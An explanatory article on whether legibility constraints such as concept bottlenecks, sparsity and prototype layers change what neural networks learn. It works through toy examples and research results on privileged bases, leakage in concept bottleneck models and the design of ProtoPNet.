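# Does imposing legible structure on a network change what it learns?

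## What it would mean for a design constraint to change learning

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. It computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the previous layer, multiplies them by its weights, adds up the results, usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, and passes the new list on. These numbers are the network's activations, and each position in a list is a unit, or neuron. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones on a set of examples. Finetuning is further training of a trained network, on new data or toward a new objective.

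The ordinary training loss depends only on a network's outputs, so the network's representation (the pattern of activations by which it encodes an input) can take any form that gets the outputs right, whether or not a person could read it. Researchers who want to understand the network can train it first and explain it afterwards with outside tools, or they can add a legibility constraint, a feature of the architecture or training meant to make the internal parts readable. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, distinguish the two approaches by where the readable parts sit. In a network that is readable by design, these parts lie on the path of the computation, so changing one changes the output. Explanations of a finished network mostly rely on approximations, which may differ from what the network computes.

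Legibility constraints come in at least four families. A concept bottleneck sends every prediction through a layer of units trained to match named concepts. A prototype network stores vectors tied to training examples and predicts by comparing new inputs with them. Activation sparsity keeps most units inactive on any given input, and the related codebook designs build each activation from a few entries in a learned list. Weight sparsity keeps most connections permanently at zero, so each unit takes input from only a few others. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) counts concept and prototype networks as self-interpretable because they produce an explanation together with the prediction, without a separate explainer.

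Whether such a constraint changes what the network learns depends on what "change" means. A change of coordinates keeps the function the same but represents it along different internal axes. A change of mechanism replaces the internal algorithm, possibly without affecting the outputs. A change of behaviour means different outputs on some inputs. It may not show up in average accuracy, because two networks that are each wrong 4% of the time may make their errors on different inputs. Readable units could accompany any of these three changes.

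### Choosing axes for free

A network with two inputs, *a* and *b*, one hidden layer of two linear units, and a single output can compute 3*a* + *b* in more than one way. One solution keeps *a* in the first hidden unit and *b* in the second, and the output unit adds them with weights 3 and 1. Another keeps *a* + *b* and *a* − *b* and uses output weights 2 and 1, since 2(*a* + *b*) + (*a* − *b*) = 3*a* + *b*. For *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, the hidden layers hold (1, 2) and (3, −1), and both networks output 5. A reader would prefer the first network, but the two give the same output for every input.

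If W₁ holds the weights into a linear hidden layer and W₂ the weights out of it, then replacing them with QW₁ and W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, derived the complete set of best solutions for two-layer linear networks whose hidden layer is at least as wide as the smaller of the input and output layers. Hidden activations vary so widely across these solutions that they could pick one whose activations draw an elephant when plotted, and the network still did its task perfectly.

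These solutions differ in other ways. Braun and colleagues found that networks robust to noise in their weights must use representations whose pattern of similarities follows the task, whereas robustness to noisy inputs does not require this. But some common training pressures don't favor readable axes. Dividing *a* + *b* and *a* − *b* by √2, and multiplying the output weights by √2 to compensate, brings the sum of the squared weights to 12, the same as in the network that uses *a* and *b*. A penalty on large weights therefore does not favor *a* and *b*.

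Large language models have some of this freedom too. Most are transformers, in which a vector called the residual stream carries activations from block to block and each block adds its result to it. According to *QuaRot* (2024), one can rotate the activations between blocks without changing the model's output if one adjusts the weights to match. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this works despite the nonlinear steps inside the blocks because each block's input weights cancel the rotation before the nonlinearity and its output weights restore it afterwards. LayerNorm, a common normalising step, is an exception because it subtracts the mean, which singles out one direction. Where the freedom holds, a designer who finds readable axes for the residual stream can adopt them without losing accuracy.

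### What takes the freedom away

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a set of axes privileged when the architecture makes those directions special. The usual cause is a nonlinear function that acts on each unit separately, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

Suppose the example's hidden layer has a ReLU, and *a* and *b* are never negative. The layer that holds (*a*, *b*) is unaffected, but the layer that holds the sum and the difference loses information when the difference is negative. The inputs (1, 2) and (0, 3) give (3, −1) and (3, −3), and the ReLU turns both into (3, 0). The correct outputs are 5 and 3, but the next layer receives identical activations, so no choice of weights can produce both. The network can still use the mixed axes, but doing so now requires a third hidden unit that holds *b* − *a*.

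Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which changes of axes each kind of nonlinearity permits. Any invertible change is permitted without a nonlinearity, but ReLU permits only reordering the units and rescaling them by positive factors. They tested this on a small image classifier by transforming one layer, freezing the network up to that point and finetuning the rest. Random reordering and rescaling did significantly less damage than random rotation. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) similarly reports that retraining could not undo a random rotation, and that the damage was worse in later layers.

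That makes individual units special, but not necessarily readable. To measure readability, Godfrey and colleagues counted how many units in ResNet-50, an image network, matched a concept from a fixed list. The count fell as they rotated the axes. In a version trained without the ReLU on the outputs of its residual blocks, rotation no longer lowered the count, but this version had far fewer matching units to begin with. The ReLU, an activation function that nobody chose for legibility, was already affecting how legible the units were.

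A narrow layer removes freedom by forcing a choice about what to keep. If the example's hidden layer is cut to one unit, that unit can hold 3*a* + *b*, and the outputs stay perfect. If the unit is instead required to hold *a*, because *a* has a name that people recognise, the network loses *b*, later layers can't recover it, and the outputs change. The requirement and the width together cause this loss, since the network could have kept both *a* and *b* with a second, unlabelled unit.

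Sparsity favors some arrangements over others. Storing *a* and *b* takes one incoming connection per hidden unit, while storing their sum and difference takes two, so a limit of one connection per unit means each unit can store only *a* or *b*. A penalty on activity can have the same effect without forbidding anything. Suppose *a* and *b* vary independently between −1 and 1 and that activations, like the firing rates of biological neurons, cannot be negative. A unit that stores *a* needs an offset of 1 to avoid going below zero. A unit that stores (*a* + *b*)/√2 needs an offset of about 1.41, so its average activity is higher. This is the intuition behind a theorem in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022), which states that in the most energy-efficient non-negative linear code for independent factors, each neuron represents at most one factor.

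Whether units mix factors depends on the factors' range as well as their independence. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for one-factor neurons, and compares the two biological constraints with ReLU and weight decay (the penalty on large weights) in machine learning. The arithmetic above shows why range matters. If *a* is always near zero when *b* is at an extreme, and vice versa, the mixed units need smaller offsets and mixing becomes the more efficient code. An efficiency pressure can therefore favour readable units on one dataset and unreadable ones on another.

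All these examples have about as many units as quantities to store. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which causes some interference between them. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in small networks trained on synthetic data. Single units then tend to be polysemantic. They respond to several unrelated features, so an active unit does not reveal which of them is present. (A monosemantic unit responds to one recognisable feature.) Polysemantic units can also occur without superposition. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* points out that a readable set of axes may exist but not line up with the units, as with the unit holding *a* + *b*. Rotation fixes that misalignment but not superposition, because superposition involves more features than axes. A constraint that gives every feature its own unit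 must therefore either add units or leave features out. Researchers still disagree about whether legibility has to reduce accuracy.

### Different algorithms, same answers

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) gives a clean case of a change of mechanism by using algorithms written by hand. The task is to decide whether a list of ten numbers, each between 1 and 10, contains every number exactly once. One can sort the list and compare it with 1, 2, 3 and so on, or count duplicates, since a list of ten without a repeat must contain all ten numbers. Sun and Toneva turned six such procedures into transformers and generated 100 variants of each. All were more than 96% accurate, so accuracy could not distinguish sorting from counting. But a score based on how well linear maps carry one network's activations into another's averaged 0.43 among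 the sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

The question is harder to answer for networks that learn their own algorithm, and one well-known example has been challenged. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on addition modulo 59, which works like adding hours on a 59-hour clock. The networks they analysed place each number on a circle. In the Clock algorithm, as they named it, the network adds the two angles, which requires multiplication. In the Pizza algorithm, it averages the two points and works out which slice of the circle the midpoint falls in. This requires only absolute values, which ReLU layers compute easily. An architectural setting that controls how much of the learned attention a network keeps appeared to determine which algorithm it learned, and networks using either one reached perfect accuracy.

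Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, reply that there is only one algorithm. They took a Clock network and a Pizza network released by Zhong and colleagues and examined groups of neurons together rather than one at a time. In the first layer after attention, where the two algorithms should differ, both networks laid the inputs out on the same flat disc, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation. The Clock network's activations also depended on the distance between the two numbers, which was supposed to be a feature of Pizza networks.

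This is strong evidence against two wholly separate algorithms, but Zhong and colleagues did measure a difference in the outputs. On their scale from 0 to 1 for how little the correct answer's score depends on that distance, their two example networks measured 0.17 and 0.85. Whether such a gap marks a second algorithm or a variant of the first depends on how detailed a description one wants. Anyone who claims that a legibility constraint changed a network's mechanism faces the same difficulty, usually in a much larger network.

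### What a fair comparison needs

A weak network may look simple because it does less, so a constrained network needs to be compared with an unconstrained one of equal skill. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares sparse models with dense ones (ordinary networks without the sparsity constraint) that have a comparable loss in pretraining, the main phase of training. Matching on loss can hide the fact that the constrained network needed far more computation to get there. Matching on compute accounts for this, but then the networks differ in skill, and any difference in their internals may come from that. Studying both what the constraint changes about learning and how much computation it adds requires both comparisons.

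If the designer adds the constraint to a trained network, the network also receives extra training, which can alter representations by itself. A control network that gets the same number of additional steps on the same data, without the constraint, shows how much the extra training changes by itself. The rotation test by Godfrey and colleagues controlled for this by giving every transformed network the same 50 extra passes through the data, so the finetuning alone could not explain why rotation did more harm than reordering.

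Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes the computation the network actually performs. The basic tool for testing it is ablation, which replaces a part's activation with zero or with its average to see what depends on that part. Gao and colleagues use the average over the pretraining data. They look for circuits, small subsets of a network's parts that reproduce its behaviour on one task. To test whether a circuit is sufficient, they ablate everything outside it, which should leave performance on the task intact. They also ablate only the circuit, and performance should collapse if the circuit is necessary.

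The explanation must also hold on data that was not used to produce it. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) ablated single weights and had a language model write a short rule for when each one matters. To score a rule, they switched the weight off everywhere except where the rule applied, which should restore the network's performance, and then switched it off only where the rule applied, which should not. On the text used to produce the rules, 21.4% of the nonzero weights they sampled in a sparse model passed, compared with 13.2% in a dense model of the same architecture. When they required rules to succeed reliably across ten fresh samples of text, the figures fell to 9.6% and 1.5%. The dense model therefore looked more than half as readable as the sparse one on the first test, but less than a sixth as readable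 on the stricter test, which gives the better estimate.

Passing such tests still doesn't identify a single algorithm. Sun and Toneva stress that one circuit can fit several high-level descriptions and that several circuits can fit the same description. Ablation is good at finding which parts matter but much weaker at establishing what they compute.

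## Concept bottlenecks and the extra information they carry

A hidden layer whose single unit must hold *a* will lose *b* if that unit holds nothing else. Similarly, the names of the units in a concept bottleneck explain a prediction only if each unit carries its own concept and nothing else. Under the usual training methods, many units carry much more, which is how a network with a concept layer can match an ordinary one even when the concepts are too few for the task.

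### An encoder, a head and two losses

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) revived an older idea and gave it its standard form. An encoder *g* turns an input *x*, such as an X-ray, into a list of concept values, ĉ = *g*(*x*). A head *f* then computes the prediction from this list alone, ŷ = *f*(ĉ). To convert an ordinary network, a designer resizes one layer to have one unit per concept and adds a concept loss to the task loss, which is the ordinary training loss on the answer *y*. The concept loss measures how far each unit is from its concept's true label *c*, so the training examples need concept labels as well as answers.

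The encoder and the head can be trained in three ways. In independent training, the encoder learns to predict the concepts and the head learns to predict answers from the true concept labels, so the head doesn't receive the encoder's outputs until test time. Sequential training starts with the same encoder but trains the head on the encoder's outputs. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise the task loss plus λ times the concept loss, where the designer chooses λ. It is the only one of the three in which the task loss affects the encoder. At λ = 0 the result is an ordinary network, and as λ grows, joint training approaches sequential training.

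Koh and colleagues tested the three schemes on two sets of images. CUB contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour. The other set contains 36,369 knee X-rays, which the network grades for arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The table gives the share of birds each model misidentified and its root-mean-square error on the knee grade.

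| Model | Bird error | Knee error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Standard network | 17.5% | 0.441 |

On the knee task, the concept layer did not increase the error, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the standard network. On the bird task, the layer raised the error by 2.4 percentage points under joint training and by more than 6 under the other two schemes. The concept labels themselves did not raise the error. A network that learned them as a side task, without having to use them to identify the species, misidentified only 16.2% of the birds. The bird task also favoured concept layers, because Koh and colleagues used a majority vote to give every bird of a species the same concept labels. The true concepts therefore almost determine the species, which is rare in practice.

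The layer also allows intervention, in which a person corrects a concept's value and the head recomputes the answer. In the knee task, supplying the true values of two concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But when Koh and colleagues lowered λ from 1 to 0.01, supplying the true concepts made the predictions slightly worse.

### A perfect detector that also encodes the answer

A small example shows how correct information can do damage. Let the concept *c* and the answer *y* be independent fair coin flips, both visible in the input. Joint training has produced a concept unit with these outputs:

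| *c* | *y* | Unit's output | Rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

The output always equals *c* when rounded to the nearest whole number, so the unit is 100% accurate as a concept detector. A head given only *c* would predict *y* correctly half the time, because *c* carries no information about *y*. But the unrounded output determines *y*, so a head that has learned the four values predicts it correctly every time.

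Suppose the image has *c* = 1 and *y* = 0. The unit outputs 0.8 and the head correctly predicts 0. A person confirms that the concept is present and sets the unit to exactly 1. The head never received a 1 in training, so its training doesn't determine what it will predict. If it treats 1 like the nearest training value, 0.9, it wrongly predicts *y* = 1. The concept reading was already correct, and making it more confident flipped the prediction. For an image with *y* = 1, the unit's output also changes from 0.9 to 1, so the head can no longer distinguish the two images and its prediction for this one is correct only by luck. If the person supplies the true concept for every image, accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

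This surplus is called leakage. It is defined using mutual information, I(A;B), which measures in bits how much learning A reduces uncertainty about B. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines two kinds. Task leakage occurs when I(Ĉᵢ;Y) > I(Cᵢ;Y), meaning the unit for concept *i* is more informative about the answer than the true concept is. Leakage between concepts occurs when I(Ĉᵢ;Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ;Cⱼ), meaning the unit is more informative about another concept *j* than the true concept *i* is. The comparison with the true concept matters because bone spurs do predict arthritis, so a bone-spur unit should carry that much information about the grade. In the example, I(C;Y) is 0 bits and I(Ĉ;Y) is 1 bit, the maximum for a coin flip.

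The example also shows why the concept loss may fail to prevent leakage. The usual loss for a yes-or-no concept is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the unit gives to the true label. It is zero for a clean unit that outputs exactly 1 or 0, and it averages 0.164 for the leaky one. But the task loss is ln 2, or 0.693, with the clean unit, because the head can only guess, and it can fall to zero with the leaky one. The total loss is therefore lower with leakage whenever 0.164λ is less than 0.693, or λ is below about 4.2. A larger λ may only push the outputs closer to 0 and 1 without removing the extra information. Outputs of 0.99 and 0.98 when *c* = 1, and of 0.02 and 0.01 when *c* = 0, carry the same bit at an average concept loss of 0.015, and they give a lower total loss than the clean unit for any λ below about 46. The remaining limit is how finely the head can distinguish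 nearby values.

### Leakage in trained networks

If a concept unit held only its concept, a network with a single concept unit should do about as well as a head that receives the concept's true value. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues made this comparison for each of the ten knee concepts in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021). Heads given the true value had errors between 0.59 and 0.80, while jointly trained networks, at the same λ that Koh and colleagues had used, had errors between 0.44 and 0.50. The gap was largest for the tenth concept, at 0.44 against 0.80. Koh and colleagues' standard network scored 0.441 on this task, so a jointly trained network with one concept unit could match an unconstrained network. Independent training gave errors between 0.58 and 0.79, close to those of the heads given true values, which suggests that joint training is the main cause of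 the gap.

It is not the only cause. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) found leakage in an encoder that had never received any signal from the task. They used images of handwritten digits, half odd and half even, and removed every 4 and 5. The two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", so the true value of both was always no, and a head given only the true values could do no better than 50% at telling odd from even. A head trained on the finished encoder's outputs reached 69%. Those outputs were probabilities that varied with how far each image lay from the encoder's boundary for a 4 or a 5. That distance depends on the digit's shape, which helps predict whether the digit is odd or even. Graded outputs therefore leak information as a by-product, even when the training loss does not reward leakage.

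A third experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues combines leakage with a missing concept. The answer was yes if at least two of three independent yes-or-no concepts were true, but the network had units for only two of them. The true values of two concepts allow at most 75% accuracy, because when they disagree the answer depends on the third and the network can only guess. Jointly trained networks exceeded 90% for every λ up to 0.1. Mahinpei and colleagues then tried to predict the missing concept from each labelled unit and got an AUC of about 0.75. AUC is the chance that a random positive example gets a higher value than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

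Results in the same paper suggest that some concept layers do little more than change the input's coordinates. On a synthetic task with two input features and three mutually exclusive concepts, a head given the true concept labels reached 74.5% accuracy. A head given the encoder's graded outputs reached 95.9%, and a network with direct access to the features reached 99.3%. Mahinpei and colleagues plotted the encoder's outputs and found the original features only mildly distorted. The outputs were named after concepts but carried almost the same information as the features, so the head could learn almost the same decision boundary.

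Standard accuracy scores can miss all of this. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) trained two networks on 3dshapes, a set of computer-generated images of simple objects, with λ at 0.1 and 0.01. Both networks scored 100% on the concepts and 100% on the task. The researchers then replaced every concept value with the true one. Compared with a head trained on the true concepts, the network with λ at 0.1 scored the same, while the one with λ at 0.01 scored 67 percentage points lower.

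Parisini and colleagues also proposed a leakage score that does not require interventions. For each concept, it subtracts I(C;Y) from I(Ĉ;Y), divides by the total uncertainty about Y, and counts negative results as zero. The unit in the coin-flip example would score 1, the maximum. Across eight test settings, the average score correlated with the accuracy lost under intervention, with coefficients from 0.49 to 0.84. The lowest coefficient came from photographs of skin lesions, one of only two real-world datasets, so the score is a useful but imprecise warning of leakage.

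They used this score to look for causes of leakage. Removing concepts from the list raised leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and using a head too simple for the task raised it in 7 of 9. Designers often choose a linear head because its weights are easy to read. But when the answer depends on the concepts in a nonlinear way, the encoder takes over the computation that the head cannot do, which makes the concept units harder to read. Raising λ reduced leakage, but it levelled off above zero, and beyond a λ of about 10 the networks began to learn the task badly.

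A concept unit can also be accurate for the wrong reason without leaking. Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel affects an output, and found that the "wing pattern" unit depended on the entire bird, even under independent training. Saliency maps can be unreliable, so Margeloiu and colleagues suspect the method as well as the network. But the result is plausible, because all birds of a species share their concept labels in this dataset, so a network that recognises the species from its head can predict the wing pattern correctly without using the wing.

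### Why the layer is not a bottleneck

In information theory, an information bottleneck keeps what a representation needs to predict a target and discards the rest. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that the two standard losses for these models enforce only the first of these requirements. The concept loss requires each concept to be recoverable from its unit, but neither loss penalises other information in the unit. A unit that somehow encoded the entire input would satisfy both losses.

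To measure the excess, Almudévar and colleagues left some known properties of the images off the concept list. They then estimated how much the layer reduced uncertainty about those properties beyond what the listed concepts revealed. On Shapes3D, another set of generated images, the task was to name an object's shape, and the unlisted properties included the colours of the floor and wall. An ordinary network's layer removed 45.5% of the uncertainty about the colours, and a concept bottleneck's removed 18.1%. For the orientation of the scene, which is irrelevant to the task, the figures were 42.7% and 20.6%. The concept loss therefore changed what information the network kept, which a change of coordinates alone would not do, but much of the extra information remained. On the bird photographs, both networks' layers removed 3.8% of the uncertainty.

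In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park (2026) tested how accurate a network can be when its concepts mean nothing. Park shuffled the concept labels among the training images, so that each image had another image's labels, and retrained the models. If a network relies on the meaning of its concepts, its accuracy should then fall to chance, which is 1% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Accuracy fell to chance for a network that passes only yes-or-no concept values to its head. Label-free CBM, an earlier design that uses continuous scores for how well an image matches a phrase, reached 65.3% with shuffled concepts and 64.8% with the real ones.

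To run this test, Park had to switch off a filter that would have removed every badly learned concept, so nobody would deploy the shuffled network by accident. The test also shows only what a retrained network can do without meaningful concepts, not that the original network ignored them. However, interventions on the original networks support the same conclusion. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, Park gave the networks the true values of 50 of the 143 concepts. Label-free CBM's accuracy fell from 86.7% to 77.8%, while the yes-or-no network's accuracy rose from 86.8% to 89.3%.

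### What the remedies give up

The most direct remedy is to round each concept value to 0 or 1 before passing it to the head. In the coin-flip example, this turns both 0.8 and 0.9 into 1, which removes the hidden bit. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports the same effect in trained networks. On artificial datasets whose concept labels are uninformative about the answer, accuracy was high with graded values but fell to about 50% with rounded ones, as it should with uninformative labels.

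How much accuracy these hard concepts lose depends on the concept list. In Park's experiments, graded values were more accurate than hard ones by 0.3 percentage points on the birds (112 concepts), 0.8 on CIFAR-10 (143 concepts) and 1.3 on CIFAR-100 (892 concepts). On Shapes3D, the listed concepts are nearly useless for naming the shape, and Almudévar and colleagues found that two designs with binary concepts scored 29.7%, while a standard concept bottleneck scored 100%. The 70-point difference measures how much of the standard model's accuracy came from outside its concepts.

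Rounding limits each unit to one bit, but 112 units together can carry far more than the 7.6 bits needed to identify one of 200 species. If the task loss can act on the encoder, it can still push some units toward wrong values that help the head. Parisini and colleagues therefore reserve the term "hard" for networks that combine rounding with independent training. Mahinpei and colleagues found a further problem using 100 meaningless concepts, each a random cut through the space of images. Even after rounding, a head could use these concepts to tell odd digits from even ones 78% of the time. This is not leakage under the formal definition, because the true labels of the random concepts carry the same information, so a concept layer can satisfy the definition without explaining anything.

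Hard concepts can regain some of their lost accuracy without leakage. Real concepts occur together. For example, a bird with a black crown usually has a black throat. Park's model represents these patterns as hidden classes, each a typical combination of concepts, and estimates how likely an image is to belong to each. When a person confirms the black crown, the model applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each class's probability by the chance of a black crown in that class and rescaling the results to sum to one. This also raises the estimate for the black throat. The model identified 72.4% of the birds, against 67.3% for the ordinary hard version and 67.5% for the graded one, and its accuracy fell to chance in the shuffled test on CIFAR-100. After five corrections, its accuracy was 96.9%, against 76.8% for the ordinary hard version.

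Almudévar and colleagues add the missing constraint as a third loss, which penalises a unit for differing from a value set only by its concept label (3 for yes and −3 for no). They also add random noise to the units. In the coin-flip example, the penalty would pull the two outputs for *c* = 1 toward the same target, and the noise would hide much of any remaining gap.

On Shapes3D, the strongest penalty removed all measurable information about the unlisted properties, but task accuracy fell from 100% to 30.1%. The weakest penalty cut the information about floor and wall colour to 2.5% and left task accuracy at 100%. Since the listed concepts alone support only about 30% accuracy, the units must still have encoded the shape, which the measurement did not cover. The penalty did less on real photographs. At its strongest, it reduced the excess information from 3.8% to 2.4% on the birds and from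 18.5% to 17.6% on CIFAR-10. Task accuracy on the birds fell from 77.6% to 73.5%, while concept accuracy hardly changed on either dataset.

Another approach adds unlabelled units beside the labelled ones to hold the extra information. In the task with three concepts and two labels, Mahinpei and colleagues added a third unit, hoping it would learn the missing concept. It did in some runs but not others, with an average AUC of 0.4. The two labelled units still predicted the missing concept with an AUC of almost 0.7. Adding the third unit did not keep this information out of the labelled units, because no loss required the network to separate it.

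Unlabelled units also form a side channel, a path by which information reaches the output without passing through the named concepts. Koh and colleagues warned that a side channel spoils intervention. If the unlabelled units also encode bone spurs, a doctor who corrects the bone-spur unit changes only one of two copies of that information.

Concept embedding models replace each concept's single number with a vector. The model still estimates the probability that each concept is present, but the head makes its predictions from the vectors. Parisini and colleagues found that these vectors always leak, and that more concept supervision increased the leakage between concepts, whereas it reduced this leakage in standard concept bottlenecks. Earlier tests on the birds had shown that such a model keeps essentially the same accuracy with up to 90% of the concepts deleted, so its accuracy cannot depend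 much on the concept list.

### When the concept list is incomplete

When the input contains information about the answer that the concepts lack (I(Y;X|C) > 0), a network without leakage cannot use it. This is why hard concepts and bottleneck penalties both reduce accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that concepts usually lack some of this information, because experts rarely know in advance every concept a task will need, and labels are expensive. A network must then leak to be accurate, so it is more useful to ask which kinds of leakage are harmless.

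In Espinosa Zarlenga's definition of benign leakage, each concept's representation must split into a part C̄ᵢ that an intervention overwrites and a residual Rᵢ that it leaves alone. Leakage is benign if it then meets two conditions. The first, sufficiency, is that the residuals contain the information about Y that the concepts lack, so that I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C). The second, localisation, is that C̄ᵢ contributes what the true concept would, so that I(Y;C̄ᵢ|Rᵢ,Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y;Cᵢ|C₋ᵢ), where the subscript −*i* means all the other concepts. The single unit in the coin-flip example fails, because setting it to 1 erases *y*. A network with *c* in one unit and *y* in a second, unlabelled unit passes, because a person can set the first unit to any value without erasing *y*.

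To encourage this arrangement, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss that measures task performance after every concept has been set to its true value. If interventions leave the residuals intact, the best possible head has an intervened loss of H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C), where H(Y|C) is the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the concepts are known, and I(Y;R|C) is how much the residuals reduce it. Training cannot change H(Y|C), so lowering the loss means putting more of the missing information into the residuals. This derivation shows sufficiency only if localisation holds. The paper hypothesises that localisation arises because training favours simple solutions, and using the inserted values is simpler than encoding the same concepts again elsewhere.

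The main experiment used the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 concepts. An independently trained network with little leakage identified 47.6% of the birds. A network with 500 unlabelled units and the new loss identified 73.3%. Its concept predictions were about as good as the first network's, with an AUC of 93.7% against 93.9%. Intervening by supplying true concepts raised its accuracy further. Without the new loss, a network of the same design barely responded to interventions. Espinosa Zarlenga reports the same pattern on several other tasks. These results refute the general claim that leakage makes intervention useless.

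They are weaker evidence that the leaky network is equally interpretable. Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights that each head used for each species. The leaky and independent networks shared 4.3 of the five on average, compared with 4.45 for two independent networks with different random starting points. But the leaky network was about 26 percentage points more accurate, and it remained ahead even when the independent network received all 22 true concepts. That advantage must come from information outside the concepts. Hundreds of small weights can together decide a prediction, and comparing only the top five would miss their effect.

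Another result in the paper weakens the case for using intervention to test what a network's units mean. Espinosa Zarlenga took an ordinary network with no concept loss, picked 22 of its units, and trained it with the new loss alone. The network responded well to interventions, although those units tracked the concepts with an AUC of only 80.8%. Successful intervention therefore shows that the head makes good use of the values people insert, but not that the network's own values stood for those concepts beforehand.

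Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that an incomplete concept list prevents any network, leaky or not, from fully explaining its predictions, but this confuses the prediction with the correct answer. In a network with hard, independently trained concepts, the 22 values completely determine the prediction, even when it is wrong, though they don't determine the species. The leaky network predicts better than this clean one but gives readers only a partial account of its predictions, while the clean one gives a full account of how the head reached its predictions. The paper also doesn't discuss shortcuts, such as a habitat that happens to go with a species in the training photographs, which an unlabelled unit can carry as easily as a missing concept.

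A medical case from Parisini and colleagues illustrates the disagreement. A network recommends cancer treatments from biopsy images, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which no biopsy concept covers, and the tumour-grade unit may learn to encode clues about this during training. A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly erase those clues. With benign leakage, the clues would be stored elsewhere and survive the correction, but the doctor would still see a list of biopsy concepts beside a recommendation that depended partly on something else. Parisini and colleagues conclude that if no one can supply the missing concepts, the task does not suit a concept-based network.

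## Prototype layers and whether matches mean what they show

A prototype network explains a prediction by showing training examples that the input resembles, so a birdwatcher can compare two pictures instead of trusting a label. It does not need a list of concepts. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known design, ProtoPNet, and tested it on the same set of bird photographs that Koh and colleagues later used for concept bottlenecks. ProtoPNet's architecture makes every prediction depend on measured similarities but does not guarantee that a person would recognise them.

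### From patches to a prediction

ProtoPNet starts with an ordinary image network, the backbone, already trained on a large set of photographs. For each bird photograph, the backbone outputs a 7 × 7 grid of patches, and each patch holds a vector of 128, 256 or 512 features. A prototype is a vector of the same length, and each of the 200 species has ten prototypes.

For each prototype, the network computes the squared distance *d*² to every patch and converts it into a similarity score:

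s = ln((*d*² + 1) / (*d*² + ε))

The small constant ε keeps the score finite when the match is perfect. Only the highest of the 49 scores counts.

Suppose that an image has three patches with two features each, that ε is 0.0001, and that a sparrow prototype lies at (0.6, 0.2).

| Patch | Squared distance | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.3) | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| (0.9, 0.6) | 0.25 | 1.61 |
| (0.1, 0.9) | 0.74 | 0.85 |

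The sparrow prototype scores 4.61, where a perfect match would score 9.21. A linear head then sums all the prototype scores for each species, weighting the species' own prototypes by 1 and all others by −0.5. If the only other prototype belongs to a finch and scores 1.61, the sparrow's total is about 3.8 and the finch's is about −0.7, so the network predicts a sparrow.

Training has three stages. In the first, the network learns its features and prototypes together while the head's weights stay fixed. The loss adds two terms to the usual classification loss. The cluster cost is the smallest squared distance between any patch of an image and any prototype of its own species, averaged over the training images. The separation cost is the negative of the same average computed with prototypes of other species, so lowering it pushes an image's patches away from those prototypes.

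The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from a training image of its species, so that the network can show that patch as the prototype's picture. This step can change predictions. In the example, if the nearest real sparrow patch lies at (0.6, 0.25), the score rises from 4.61 to 5.95. Chen and colleagues proved that a correct prediction stays correct if its lead over the runner-up is large enough, the prototypes move little enough, and some other conditions hold. The last stage adjusts only the head and pushes the negative weights toward zero, so that the network relies less on evidence such as "this does not look like a finch".

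### What the losses do to the features

Ordinary training only requires features that let the last layer separate the species. A species' features can occupy a long, thin region as long as they stay on the right side of the boundaries. The cluster cost instead pulls at least one patch of every image toward one of its species' ten points, and the separation cost keeps the image's patches away from other species' points.

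Rotating the patch vectors and the prototypes together leaves these distances unchanged, so the two loss terms do not favour readable axes. Each feature in a patch vector can remain as polysemantic as in an ordinary network. The loss terms do change the points' positions relative to one another, which no rotation can do. Chen and colleagues found that, after training, the patches nearest to a prototype generally showed the same part of a bird and mostly came from the prototype's own species. The exceptions were usually background patches, which they could remove automatically.

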